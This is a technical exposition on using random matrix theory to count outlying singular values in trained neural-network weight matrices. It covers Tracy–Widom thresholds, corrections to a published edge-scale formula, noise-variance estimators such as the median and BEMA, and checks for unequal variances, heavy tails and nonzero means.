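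The original constants were less accurate for long, thin matrices. For 5000 × 5 matrices, 96.9% of the values fell below the 95% point, so a test meant to give 5% false alarms gave 3%. Replacing n − 1 and m by n − ½ and m − ½ in both formulas brought the figure to 95.3%. Ma also proved that this change reduces the error from order m^(−1/3) to order m^(−2/3) for non-square matrices whose shorter side is an even number. Simulations of square and odd-sided matrices showed no loss of accuracy. The change makes little difference for weight matrices of ordinary size. It lowers the centre by 0.02 units for the 1024 × 4096 matrix and by less than 0.1 units for the 64 × 768 one.

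Johnstone, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions, Statistics and Tests Derived from Random Matrix Theory*, document the R package RMTstat, which does these calculations. Its function qtw returns percentiles of the law, and WishartMaxPar returns the centre and scale with the refined constants. The centre and scale are for s²/n, not s². The argument beta is the order of the law (1 for real matrices, 2 for complex ones), not the aspect ratio. Entering 2 for a real matrix would give lower percentiles and too many outliers.

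One trained weight matrix is enough to test the null model, because the test needs only one observation and a known distribution to compare it with. Martin and Mahoney doubted that the Tracy–Widom law could usually help with trained networks, because training produces only one copy of each weight matrix, which is too few to check whether the largest value follows F₁. They do suggest using the law for borderline cases, along with training the network many times and comparing the results, which takes more computation.

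### The edge-scale formula in Martin and Mahoney

Martin and Mahoney use their own formula for the fluctuation at the edge. With m for the shorter side and Q = n/m, their right-hand side for s²/n is

(1/√Q) · (λ₊)^(2/3) · m^(−2/3).

Johnstone's scale, divided by n and simplified for large n, is

(1/√Q) · σ²(1 + 1/√Q)^(4/3) · m^(−2/3),

which is also the form in *An introduction to random matrix theory*. Because λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)², the factor (λ₊)^(2/3) contains σ^(4/3) where σ² belongs. The two formulas agree only when σ = 1, and otherwise Martin and Mahoney's is off by a factor of σ^(−2/3). A change of units exposes the problem. Multiplying every weight by ten must multiply fluctuations in s² by 100, but it multiplies (λ₊)^(2/3) by only about 21.5.

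The same formula appears in *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory*, where it is correct because the data are stock returns rescaled to unit variance. The error is small in Martin and Mahoney's own setting, where the fitted variance is close to 1. For the 512 × 512 layer, whose fitted variance is 0.8, the formula gives a unit that is 8% too wide. With σ = 0.02, it gives a unit 13.6 times the correct width. One unit above the edge of the 1024 × 4096 matrix would then be 1.968 instead of 1.923, and the analyst would miss an outlier at 1.95, which is more than eight true units above the centre.

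The left-hand side has a separate problem. Martin and Mahoney print it as a squared distance, ‖λ_max − λ₊‖², and the square is almost certainly a misprint. Under a literal reading, the distance is the square root of the right-hand side and scales as m^(−1/3), which contradicts their own statement that the fluctuations scale as m^(−2/3). With σ = 1 and a 1024 × 4096 matrix, the literal reading widens the unit in s²/n from 0.0085 to 0.092. With σ = 0.02, both errors together put the threshold on s at about 5.6, nearly three times the edge.

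These details matter beyond the paper because software implements the theory. According to PyPI's *WeightWatcher* page, the open-source tool of that name analyses trained networks without their data and builds on Martin and Mahoney's theory. Anyone who takes outlier counts from such a tool can find out by experiment which version of the formula it applies:

- Generate a 1024 × 4096 Gaussian matrix with σ = 1, replace its largest singular value by 97 and rebuild the matrix. The edge is 96, and 97 lies between five and six true units above it. A tool that reads the formula as a distance counts this value as an outlier, and a tool that takes the square root does not, because its threshold is about 97.9.
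- Multiply the matrix by 0.02 and run the tool again. The count should stay the same. If it drops to zero, the tool has the wrong power of σ.

Martin and Mahoney also state that the largest deviation is at most about 0.02 for the networks they consider, whose shorter sides are about 400 or more. For m = 400 and σ = 1, their formula gives 0.02 or less only if Q is about 3 or more. It gives 0.046 for a 400 × 400 matrix, and a square matrix needs sides of about 1,400 to reach 0.02. "Maximum" is also too strong, because the formula gives one Tracy–Widom unit, and the largest eigenvalue exceeds the centre by more than that in about one noise matrix in twenty.

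### Testing many matrices at once

The 5% false-alarm rate is per matrix. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each (four for attention and three for the feed-forward part), or 224 in total. If all of them were pure noise, a test at 5% would flag about 11 on average, whether or not the matrices are independent. If they are independent, the number of false alarms usually lies between 5 and 18, and the chance of none is about one in 100,000. With the plain edge instead of the 95% threshold, the expected number is between 35 and 40.

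Dividing weight matrices more finely raises the number of tests. The 32 query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B contain 1,024 heads, so testing each head at the 5% level would flag about 51 by chance. An analyst who tries three reshapes of a convolutional layer and reports the one with the most outliers has also run three tests.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 224 matrices, each test may have a false-alarm rate of only 0.022%, and the corresponding quantile of F₁ is about 4.0. For 1,024 heads it is about 4.7. These thresholds keep the chance of any false alarm across the network at or below 5%, whether or not the matrices are independent. The correction raises the threshold only slightly because the law's upper tail falls quickly. In a 1024 × 4096 matrix with σ = 0.02, the threshold rises from 1.923 to 1.934. There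 is little reason to skip the correction when the outliers of interest are dozens of units above the edge.

To test whether a network contains structure anywhere, an analyst can compare the number of matrices that exceed their 95% thresholds with the number expected from noise. If 60 of 224 matrices exceed their thresholds and noise would produce about 11, most of the 60 are real departures from the null model. This comparison does not show which ones, so a claim about a particular layer still needs the stricter threshold.

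### The second, third and tenth singular values

F₁ describes only the largest singular value under pure noise. Each lower value has its own distribution. The counting argument from the start puts the tenth-largest value about 13 units below the edge, or near 1.87 in the 1024 × 4096 example. Looking up the tenth value in a table of F₁ therefore gives a probability that applies only to the largest value.

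A comparison with F₁ still makes sense if the analyst supposes that nine learned directions account for the top nine values and asks whether the tenth is noise. When a matrix is the sum of a noise matrix and a rank-nine matrix, Weyl's inequality implies that its tenth singular value cannot exceed the largest singular value of the noise. So if the tenth value lies above the 95% threshold, either the learned part has at least ten directions or the largest singular value of the noise is above the threshold, which happens at most 5% of the time. The threshold for the first value is valid for the tenth, but it is conservative because the tenth value will typically be smaller than the noise maximum.

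Ma applies the same reasoning step by step. To test for more than k signals, Ma estimates the noise variance from the values not yet attributed to signal, scales the (k + 1)-th largest value by that estimate, and compares the result with F₁ for the correspondingly smaller matrix. The resulting p-values are upper bounds. For a table of 88 students' exam scores in five subjects, the first two tests gave p-values below one in a million and about 0.0001, and the third gave 0.10, so a sequential test at 5% stops at two common factors. The fourth test, taken alone, gave 0.02. Testing every value separately would therefore have classed the fourth factor as real and the third as noise, which is inconsistent because the third value is larger than the fourth.

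A conservative test can also miss a cluster of values just inside the edge. In the 1024 × 4096 example, noise should place about three singular values between 1.90 and 1.92. If a trained matrix has ten there and none above 1.92, no value crosses the threshold, yet the matrix does not look like noise with σ = 0.02. The excess might come from many weak learned directions or from an estimate of σ that is slightly too low, and a test based on F₁ cannot distinguish the two.

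F₁ also does not describe the outliers. Once a learned direction is strong enough to leave the bulk, its singular value fluctuates approximately as a Gaussian, with a relative width that shrinks as the −1/2 power of the matrix size, according to *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory*. The number of Tracy–Widom units between an outlier and the edge therefore measures how badly the null model fails, not the uncertainty in the learned direction's strength. When the direction is too weak to leave the bulk, the largest singular value still follows F₁ in the limit, so the test flags large matrices containing such a direction hardly more often than pure noise.

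## Estimating the noise variance

The bulk edge σ(√n + √m) is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the noise entries. The examples so far used a known σ, which is available only for simulated or freshly initialised matrices. A trained matrix contains noise and learned weights added together, so the analyst must estimate σ from their sum. If learned structure inflates the estimate, the edge is too high and real outliers fall below it. If the estimate is too low, singular values that come from noise lie above the edge.

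### How far an error in σ moves the edge

A 1% error in σ moves the edge of the 1024 × 4096 matrix with σ = 0.02 by more than five Tracy–Widom units, so an analyst needs σ to within about 0.2% to place that edge within one unit. The same 1% error moves the edge by about 8 units in a 4096 × 4096 matrix, 3 units in a 128 × 4096 matrix and 1.3 units in a 64 × 768 matrix.

Suppose that this matrix is pure noise and the analyst uses the 95% threshold. The Marchenko–Pastur density near the edge can be used to estimate how many noise values land above the threshold when σ is underestimated. On average, there are about two if the estimate is 1% too low, six or seven if it is 2% too low, and about 27 if it is 5% too low. An estimate that is 1% too high creates no false outliers, but it would hide any real outlier between 1.923 and 1.943.

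Sampling error in σ is seldom the problem. If the matrix's 4.2 million entries are Gaussian noise, their standard deviation estimates σ with a standard error of about 0.035%, which shifts the predicted edge by about a fifth of a Tracy–Widom unit. Bias matters more, and it differs between estimators.

### The variance at initialisation

The easiest choice is the variance the software used to draw the initial weights, for example 2/(m + n) under the Glorot scheme. This value is exact before training if the analyst knows how the software actually initialized the weights. In Martin and Mahoney's 512 × 512 layer, the edge lay at 3.2 instead of the nominal 4, so the nominal σ was about 12% too high.

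Training then changes the noise. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.0001, plain gradient descent multiplies each weight by 0.999999 per step, in addition to the learning update. After 100,000 steps the random starting values have shrunk by about 10%, and the edge has moved from 1.92 to 1.74. An analyst who kept the old edge would miss any learned singular values between the two. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, with a proof for a simplified network, that under weight decay the random part vanishes as training approaches a minimum of the loss. They also note that each update adds some noise, because it is computed from a random batch of possibly noisy data.

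The initial variance is therefore suitable for checking code on an untrained network, or for analyzing a network in what Thamm and colleagues call the lazy regime, where the weights barely change during training. For any other matrix, the analyst should estimate σ from the trained weights.

### The variance of all the entries

The simplest estimate from the trained weights is their mean square,

σ̂² = (1/mn) Σ wᵢⱼ² = (1/mn) Σ sᵢ².

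Martin and Mahoney estimate the same quantity from shuffled matrices. They recommend shuffling the weights at least 100 times and fitting a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the resulting spectra. Shuffling preserves the sum of squares, so the repeats give no information about σ beyond what the original entries provide. They do show how much the edge fluctuates and whether a shuffled copy has outliers of its own, as some do.

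Estimating σ from all the entries of the matrix counts the learned part as noise. If the outliers hold a share p of the total squared norm, σ̂ is too high by a factor of about 1/√(1 − p). Martin and Mahoney call the shuffled variance a slight over-estimate, which is fair when p is small. In their 512 × 512 layer, the largest squared singular value, 7.2, is about 1.8% of the total. This value alone raises σ̂ by 0.9% and the Marchenko–Pastur edge by about two Tracy–Widom units.

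With p = 10%, σ̂ is about 5% too high, and the edge of the 1024 × 4096 matrix moves from 1.92 to 2.02. That is nearly 30 Tracy–Widom units. The effect on what the analyst can detect is large too. A learned direction of strength θ (the singular value of the learned part) produces an outlier at

s² = (θ² + nσ²)(θ² + mσ²)/θ²,

so it needs a strength of 0.91 to reach the true edge and 1.28 to reach the inflated one. Directions between those two strengths disappear from the count because other, stronger directions are present.

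The mean square is still worth computing. It takes one line of code and is accurate for matrices with no outliers or only very weak ones. If the matrix is noise plus a low-rank learned part, the mean square also gives an upper limit on the noise variance, which is a useful check on other estimates.

### Removing the outliers and repeating

An obvious correction is to leave the outliers out of the sum. Martin and Mahoney give a rule of thumb for this, which in the notation used here is

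σ̂² = (Σ sᵢ² − sum of the K outlying sᵢ²) / (mn).

The rule overcorrects a little because removing an outlier also removes the noise along its input and output directions. After the analyst removes K outliers, the remainder behaves like the noise of an (m − K) × (n − K) matrix, so (m − K)(n − K) is a better divisor than mn. With ten outliers in a 1024 × 4096 matrix, the change in divisor raises the estimate of σ by 0.6%, which moves the predicted edge of the noise by about three Tracy–Widom units.

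The estimate of σ depends on which singular values the analyst has removed as outliers, and identifying outliers requires an estimate of σ. Analysts usually start by estimating σ from all the singular values, then remove the outliers, re-estimate σ from the rest, and repeat until the number of outliers stops changing.

The example is the 1024 × 4096 matrix with six outliers, one at 12.9 and five at 1.95, 1.96, 1.97, 1.98 and 1.99. Together the six outliers hold 10% of the squared norm. The table shows the rounds, using the divisor (m − K)(n − K) and the 95% threshold.

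| Round | Values removed | Estimate of σ | Threshold | Outliers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02099 | 2.019 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02004 | 1.927 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.01998 | 1.922 | 6 |

A single pass would have found only one outlier. The second pass finds the other five because the value at 12.9 caused almost all of the inflation.

Repeating the estimate works well when a few strong outliers account for most of the excess and there is a gap below them. It can fail when the excess comes from many weak outliers, because together they can raise the first estimate enough to put the threshold above all of them. The analyst then removes nothing and keeps the first estimate. Starting from a lower σ, the analyst might count all of them as outliers and find that answer equally stable. A spectrum with a gradual tail, such as Lauditi and colleagues found in an ImageNet network, is also a problem.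 Each round can lower the edge a little and expose a few more values, with no natural stopping point. So the method needs a starting value that depends as little as possible on the top of the spectrum.

### The median singular value

The middle of the spectrum barely responds to a few large values. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, use this to estimate σ from a single number, the median singular value:

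σ̂ = s_med / √(n · μ_β).

Here μ_β is the median of the Marchenko–Pastur law for noise variance 1 and aspect ratio β. It has no simple formula, but two tables of coefficients in their paper give it by division:

| β | μ_β | Median singular value of noise, divided by σ√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.808 |
| 0.75 | 0.743 | 0.862 |
| 0.5 | 0.831 | 0.911 |
| 0.25 | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| 0.1 | 0.966 | 0.983 |
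| 0.05 | 0.983 | 0.992 |

In the 1024 × 4096 example, pure noise has a median singular value of 0.02 × 64 × 0.957 = 1.225, and dividing by 64 × 0.957 recovers σ = 0.02. The constant 0.957 depends on the matrix's shape, and using the wrong constant biases σ̂ by a fixed percentage that more data will not reduce. Gavish and Donoho's printed equation for μ_β omits a factor of 1/β. It is correct for square matrices but has no solution when β is below 1/2. Their tables agree with the correct density.

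Gavish and Donoho prove that σ̂ converges to the true σ when the number of learned directions stays fixed while the matrix grows. In a finite matrix, σ̂ is biased slightly upward, because K outliers at the top push every noise value K places down the ranking, so the median falls on a slightly larger noise value. For the matrix with six outliers the bias is about 0.2%, one Tracy–Widom unit, compared with 5% for the mean square. Ten outliers give about 0.3%. With a hundred outliers, a tenth of all the singular values, the bias grows to about 3.5% and the estimated edge rises to 1.99. The bias grows with the number of outliers but hardly depends on their size.

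The method needs only one or two singular values out of a thousand because the singular values of a random matrix repel each other, which keeps each one close to its expected position. In the 1024 × 4096 example, the median singular value of pure noise varies by only about 0.1% between matrices.

For a square matrix, the threshold in the title of Gavish and Donoho's paper is 2.309σ√n, about 15% above the bulk edge at 2σ√n, because it is chosen to keep only the components that improve a reconstruction of the hidden signal. Their σ̂ is suitable for counting outliers, but their threshold is not. The constant μ_β assumes white noise, meaning independent entries with equal variance, so its square-matrix value of 0.653 no longer applies when the noise is correlated. *ScreeNOT* (2020) provides a more general reconstruction threshold for that case.

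### Reading σ off an edge, and the layer with 9 or 18 outliers

The edge formula also works in reverse. An analyst who can see where the bulk ends in a histogram can take that point, s_edge, and compute

σ̂ = s_edge / (√n + √m).

Martin and Mahoney recommend this method, which they state for s²/n. It ignores the outliers, and a person can often place the edge well when a clear gap separates it from the outliers. But the estimate contains no information beyond the choice of edge. That choice also determines the outlier count, so σ̂ is useful only for drawing the corresponding curve and checking whether it fits the rest of the histogram.

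Martin and Mahoney trained MiniAlexNet, a small version of AlexNet, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 images and no explicit regularisation. They examined the weight matrix of the first fully connected layer, whose longer side is about 10.67 times its shorter one. Before training, its spectrum followed the Marchenko–Pastur curve. Within a few passes through the data, a group of large singular values separated from the bulk, and the largest squared singular value (divided by n) then rose from about 3 to about 4. To get a smoother histogram, they trained the network ten times from different random starts and pooled the final spectra.

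They then fitted the bulk in two ways:

- In the first fit, they placed the edge where the bulk of the histogram visibly ends. The curve matched the end of the bulk but predicted more singular values just below it than the histogram contained. To make this fit they removed 9 "spikes", their word for outliers.
- In the second fit, they lowered the edge until the curve matched the histogram just below it. A thin group of values was then left just above the edge, and this fit required removing 18. They describe the result either as 18 spikes or as 9 spikes plus 9 values that are "bleeding out" of the bulk.

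Both fits come from the same data. Martin and Mahoney consider the second more appropriate if one assumes that a Marchenko–Pastur distribution describes the bulk very well. They add that the right choice can be hard to see from the histogram of a single training run, and that the best way to automate it "remains open".

A small difference in the estimate of σ can produce the gap between the two counts. In a 384 × 4096 pure-noise matrix, which has this layer's aspect ratio, lowering the edge by about 3% puts nine singular values above it. So the nine disputed values could be noise above an edge set slightly too low, or weak learned directions that would fall below an edge set slightly too high. The nine well-separated values lie above both edges, so "at least 9, possibly 18" describes this layer better than either number alone.

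The same experiments show why σ from one network shouldn't be reused for another. When Martin and Mahoney added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, the outliers became much larger, while the fitted variance of the bulk fell, and the edge fell with it.

### Fitting a smoothed density

An analyst can also fit the whole curve instead of matching one point. Thamm and colleagues did this for the second hidden layer of their network with 512 units per layer. They smoothed the spectrum over a window of 15 neighbouring singular values, then fitted a modified Marchenko–Pastur density with the lower end fixed at the smallest observed singular value and the upper end and σ² free. In the ordinary law σ determines the upper end, so the modified curve has one extra parameter.

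The extra parameter can be read as an estimate of the share of the spectrum that still follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, because it lets the area under the fitted curve differ from 1. For a square matrix whose smallest singular value is near zero, the area is a²/(4nσ²), where a is the fitted upper end, and this equals 1 only when a = 2σ√n. If 98% of the singular values belong to the bulk, the fit can lower the curve by 2% by raising σ to 1% above a/(2√n), the value that the upper end implies. The upper end is therefore the number to use for counting outliers, since a 1% change in σ amounts to about two units in a matrix of this size.

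The fit makes good use of the data and can be checked directly by eye. Applied to the trained layer, it showed a bulk with parameters similar to those before training, plus some larger singular values that the random control did not have. Smoothing makes the fit less suited to borderline cases. In a 512 × 512 noise matrix, the top 15 singular values span about 8% of the edge, so a 15-value window blurs the region where an analyst needs to place a sharp cut-off.

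### Regressing the bulk on its predicted positions

Ke, Ma and Lin (2020), in *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix*, combine the median's resistance to outliers with the use of many singular values. They call the method BEMA, for bulk eigenvalue matching analysis, and developed it for data such as gene measurements. For a weight matrix it works as follows:

1. Compute xₖ = sₖ²/n for every singular value and sort them from largest to smallest.
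2. Drop the top 20% and the bottom 20%, keeping the middle 60%.
3. For each remaining rank k, compute qₖ, the point that a share k/m of the Marchenko–Pastur law with variance 1 lies above.
4. If the bulk is noise with variance σ², then xₖ ≈ σ²qₖ. Plotted against each other, the two should form a straight line through the origin with slope σ². Least squares gives the slope as σ̂² = Σqₖxₖ / Σqₖ².
5. Count the values of xₖ above σ̂²[(1 + √β)² + t·n^(−2/3)·β^(−1/6)·(1 + √β)^(4/3)], where t is a percentile of the Tracy–Widom law.

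The second term in the last step is t Tracy–Widom units, because the expression is Johnstone's scale rewritten for s²/n. Ke and colleagues use the 90% point by default, about 0.45, which allows a false outlier in one noise matrix in ten. They call this rate β, but here β means the aspect ratio. In the same picture, the median estimator draws its line through the origin and one point, while BEMA uses hundreds of points. Ke and colleagues also mention solving a system of nonlinear equations for σ or minimising the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions, but they prefer the regression because it is much easier to compute.

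One test of BEMA used simulated data with 1,000 samples of 500 variables, a noise variance of 2 and ten planted signals. A plot of the sorted eigenvalues had bends after the 6th, 7th, 10th and 11th values, so the common method of looking for an "elbow" gave no clear answer. BEMA fitted a regression to 300 middle eigenvalues, estimated the variance at 2.04 and correctly counted ten outliers.

The 2% overestimate of the variance is about what one would expect because, as with the median, the ten signals push every noise value ten places down the ranking. At this matrix size the error amounts to 2.5 Tracy–Widom units, more than five times the 0.45-unit margin the method deliberately adds, so the real false-alarm rate was well below the nominal 10%. The method still counted every planted signal because they were near 7 and the threshold was about 5.97, but it would have missed a weak signal at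 5.9. An analyst can remove most of the bias by running BEMA once, discarding the K outliers it finds, and running it again on the remaining values as if they were the spectrum of a matrix with K fewer rows and columns.

BEMA works best when outliers are few compared with the share of singular values it discards. If a fifth or more of the singular values are outliers, they enter the regression and inflate the slope. Ke and colleagues found that the exact share discarded hardly affects the result as long as it isn't too small.

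They also use two percentiles to get a confidence interval for the count. For a 95% interval, they count the singular values above the 97.5% point of the largest noise value, then those above the 2.5% point. In the 1024 × 4096 matrix, these cut-offs are roughly 1.925 and 1.907. The interval accounts for random fluctuation of the edge but not for error in σ̂. An error of up to 1% in either direction could put the edge anywhere from 1.901 to 1.939, a range about twice as wide as the gap between the cut-offs.

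A second version of BEMA gives each variable its own noise variance, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean σ² and a parameter θ that controls how unequal the variances are. The method runs the same kind of regression for each candidate θ and keeps the one with the smallest error. Because no formula gives the threshold in this case, the method simulates 500 noise matrices from the fitted model and uses the 90th percentile of their largest eigenvalues. In a test with σ² = 1, θ = 10 and five planted signals, the simple version failed visibly because the points didn't lie on a line through the origin. The second version estimated σ² as 1.02 and θ as 10.39, and found all five signals. For a weight matrix, unequal variances would correspond to some neurons having noisier weights than others. However, a model that allows unequal variances can also absorb weak learned structure into the noise.

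### BEMA in neural-network pruning

Researchers have applied the simple version of BEMA to weight matrices mainly to prune them, that is, to delete weights the network can do without. Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, first tested it on a case with a known answer. They added a fixed matrix, defined by a formula, to a square matrix of standard Gaussian noise, whose edge in s²/n is 4, and BEMA returned an edge of approximately 4. The share of the spectrum they discarded made little difference once it was large enough, and the threshold changed with the false-alarm rate as expected. In their pruning experiments they discarded 10% at each end of the spectrum and allowed a 10% false-alarm rate.

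In their 2025 paper on vision transformers (image classifiers built from attention layers), Berlyand and colleagues show fits with a false-alarm rate of 80%. At that rate, the cut-off lies below the Marchenko–Pastur edge, and four out of five pure-noise matrices would show at least one "outlier". This is reasonable in pruning, where mistaking a noise direction for signal only means keeping a few extra parameters. It would be a poor choice for claiming that a layer has learned something, so an outlier count from a pruning paper should be reported with its false-alarm rate.

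Least squares gives a slope for any set of points, so the regression returns a σ̂ and a threshold even when the fitted curve does not describe the bulk. In one layer of one of these transformers, 99.73% of the singular values lay below the threshold, and the fit error (the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions in the middle of the spectrum) was 0.01. In another layer, only 73% lay below the threshold and the error was 0.74. Calling the remaining 27% "outliers" would mean little, because the fitted curve does not describe that layer's bulk.

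### An order of steps, and a count over a range of σ

The estimators complement each other, and all of them are cheap once the singular values are known. A sensible order is:

1. Compute the mean square of all the entries. For noise plus a few learned directions, σ should not be above it.
2. Estimate σ from the middle of the spectrum, with the median for a quick answer and BEMA for a careful one.
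3. With that σ, count the singular values above the edge plus the Tracy–Widom margin, remove them, and recompute the mean square of the rest with the divisor (m − K)(n − K). Repeat until the count is stable.
4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3. If they differ by much more than 1%, the matrix probably isn't equal-variance noise plus a few outliers, and further rounds of estimation won't repair that.
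5. Repeat the count for a range of σ around the best estimate, at least 1% either way and wider if the estimators disagree by more.

Step 2 starts from the middle of the spectrum because of the circularity. The strongest outliers then have little effect on the first threshold used in the repeated removal.

For the example with outliers at 12.9 and from 1.95 to 1.99, the last step gives the following counts at the 95% thresholds. The first two counts include the average number of noise values that a low σ leaves above the threshold.

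| Error in σ | Threshold | Count |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | 1.885 | about 13 |
| −1% | 1.904 | about 8 |
| 0 | 1.923 | 6 |
| +1% | 1.943 | 6 |
| +2% | 1.962 | 4 |
| +3% | 1.981 | 2 |
| +4% | 2.000 | 1 |

If σ is known only to within 2%, an analyst should report between 4 and 13 outliers, with 6 as the best estimate. The value at 12.9 is an outlier despite this uncertainty, since the estimate of σ would have to be more than six times too high for that value to fall within the noise bulk.

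## Checking that the null model fits the matrix

The edge σ(√n + √m) holds for independent entries with mean zero, one common variance and not too many extreme values. A matrix with no learned structure can violate any of these conditions, and its largest singular values may then exceed the edge even if the estimate of σ is exact. An analyst can detect most of these violations by inspecting the entries, without computing singular values.

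### Rows or columns of unequal variance

Suppose that half the rows of the 1024 × 4096 matrix have 1.5 times the average variance and the other half have 0.5 times. The mean square of all the entries still gives σ = 0.02, so the plain Marchenko–Pastur edge stays at 1.92. But the noise band now reaches 2.15, and about 70 of the 1,024 singular values lie above 1.92. An analyst who relied on the plain edge would report these as outliers, even though the entries are independent random numbers.

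To find the true edge, the analyst needs a more general version of the self-consistent equation behind the Marchenko–Pastur law. If row i has variance tᵢ, the equation becomes

z = −1/h + (1/n) Σ tᵢ/(1 + tᵢh),

where h is the Stieltjes transform for the larger product, WᵀW/n. The band begins where the right-hand side, plotted against real values of h, has a turning point, because the real solution disappears there. Writing h = −c at that point leads to the recipe of El Karoui (2007), in *Tracy–Widom Limit for the Largest Eigenvalue*:

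1. Find the c between 0 and 1/t_max for which (1/n) Σ (tᵢc/(1 − tᵢc))² = 1.
2. The upper edge of s²/n is 1/c + (1/n) Σ tᵢ/(1 − tᵢc).
3. One Tracy–Widom unit in s² is (n^(1/3)/c) · [1 + (1/n) Σ (tᵢc/(1 − tᵢc))³]^(1/3).

With equal variances, c is 1/(σ²(1 + √β)) and step 2 gives the usual edge, σ²(1 + √β)². In the example with two kinds of row, c is 0.492/σ² and the edge of s²/n rises from 2.25σ² to 2.83σ². The edge in s is then 2.154, with a unit of 0.0047 instead of 0.0036.

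El Karoui proved that the largest value follows a Tracy–Widom law around this edge when the entries are complex Gaussians. *Tracy-Widom at Each Edge of Real Covariance and MANOVA Estimators* (Fan and Johnstone, 2017) proves the result for real entries, such as weights. The theorem has the same centre and scale, and gives the order-1 law F₁ used for equal variances. It holds for any independent entries with bounded moments, and also covers the inner edges that appear when very unequal variances split the band into separate pieces.

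Both theorems require a fair number of rows with variances near the largest one, so they don't cover a single noisy row. If one row of the 1024 × 4096 matrix has twice the variance of the others, the matrix has a singular value near 2.02, well above the edge at 1.92. For β = 1/4, one row produces an outlier by itself once its variance exceeds 1.5 times the common value.

Small differences in variance between rows also move the edge. If half the rows have 0.9 times the average variance and half have 1.1 times, the edge moves up by about 0.9%, or five Tracy–Widom units. This spread is easy to see in the mean square of each row, because for Gaussian noise these averages should scatter by only √(2/n), or 2.2% here. The column averages should scatter by √(2/m), or 4.4%.

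An analyst who finds a larger scatter can use the observed row averages as the tᵢ. Chance scatter in these averages raises the calculated edge by only about a quarter of a unit. Like BEMA's version for unequal variances, this method can treat learned structure as noise. For unequal columns, the same method applies to the transposed matrix.

If the variances differ across both rows and columns, there is less theory to rely on. *Edge universality of separable covariance matrices* (2018) shows that the fluctuations at the edge do not depend on the distribution of the entries, but it does not prove the Tracy–Widom limit itself, which it states only as a belief. It is safer to simulate a few hundred noise matrices with the observed row and column variances and set the threshold from their largest singular values.

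### A few very large entries

A matrix with a single nonzero entry a has one nonzero singular value, |a|. A very large entry in a noise matrix therefore acts like a learned direction of strength |a| and pushes a singular value out of the bulk when |a| exceeds σ(mn)^(1/4). For the 1024 × 4096 matrix, this threshold is about 45σ. The largest of 4.2 million Gaussian entries is typically only about 5σ, far below the threshold.

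Heavy-tailed entries can create outliers even when the matrix is pure noise. Suppose an entry has absolute value above u with probability u^(−α) for u above 1. The largest absolute value among the mn entries of an m × n matrix then grows like (mn)^(1/α), while the absolute value needed to create an outlier grows like (mn)^(1/4), so the borderline is α = 4. In a 1024 × 4096 matrix, the expected number of entries large enough to create an outlier is about nine for α = 3 and 0.006 for α = 5. For α = 4, it is one quarter at every matrix size.

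Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, proved the exact criterion. The Tracy–Widom law holds for the largest value if and only if

u⁴ · P(|entry| ≥ u) → 0 as u grows,

where the entries have variance 1. The theorem allows for unequal row variances. In the example with α = 4 the product stays constant instead of vanishing, so the law fails. Ding and Yang's condition is slightly weaker than a finite fourth moment. They construct a distribution with an infinite fourth moment that still satisfies it, and there the largest singular value still follows Tracy–Widom in the limit, although it no longer converges to the edge with probability one. The criterion originated in work on symmetric matrices, *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Edge Universality of Wigner matrices* (2012). Until then the best proof had required slightly more than twelve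 finite moments.

When the tail is heavier than this, the largest entries take over. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007), in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, proved that for α below 4 the top singular values behave like the largest entries of the matrix. With b = (mn)^(1/α), the probability that the largest singular value stays below y·b tends to

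exp(−y^(−α)).

This is a Fréchet distribution, which statisticians use for the maximum of many heavy-tailed numbers, and it is very wide. For α = 3, its median is 1.13b, its 95% point is 2.7b and its 99% point is 4.6b. Under the Tracy–Widom law, the 95% and 99% thresholds for the 1024 × 4096 matrix differ by only about 0.2%. So there is no longer a sharp edge above which a singular value is clearly not noise.

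A histogram of the spectrum doesn't reveal heavy-tailed entries, because the bulk still follows the Marchenko–Pastur law as long as the tail exponent α is above 2. An analyst also can't check a moment condition on one finite matrix, because every average over its entries is finite. The analyst can instead compare the largest entries with σ(mn)^(1/4), set the few that exceed it to zero, and recompute the spectrum. If an outlier vanishes, those entries were its source, though they may still be something the network learned.

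Many trained networks have weight matrices with heavy-tailed spectra, but this doesn't mean the weights themselves are heavy-tailed. A matrix with no unusually large weights can have a heavy-tailed spectrum if the weights are strongly correlated.

### A non-zero mean

If the entries have mean μ instead of zero, the matrix is noise plus a constant matrix of rank one, whose only nonzero singular value is |μ|√(mn). In the 1024 × 4096 matrix, √(mn) is 2,048, so a mean of only 0.001, a twentieth of σ, gives the constant matrix a singular value of 2.05 and produces an outlier at about 2.53 in the full matrix.

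The outlier appears as soon as |μ| exceeds σ/(mn)^(1/4), here about 2% of σ. A mean that large is easy to detect, because the average of 4.2 million noise entries differs from zero by only about 0.05% of σ. The entries of the outlier's singular vectors also all have about the same size and sign. Subtracting the mean from every matrix entry removes the outlier. If each row has a different mean, there is still only one extra outlier, and subtracting each row's average removes it.

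### Orthogonal initialisation

Some networks start from orthogonal initialisation, which draws a random matrix whose entries are not independent. Its rows are exactly perpendicular and of equal length, so its singular values are all equal, usually to 1. The individual entries still look like Gaussian noise with variance 1/n, where n is the number of columns. If the entries of a 1024 × 4096 matrix were independent with that variance, its singular values would lie in a band from 0.5 to 1.5, but with orthogonal initialisation all 1,024 are 1.

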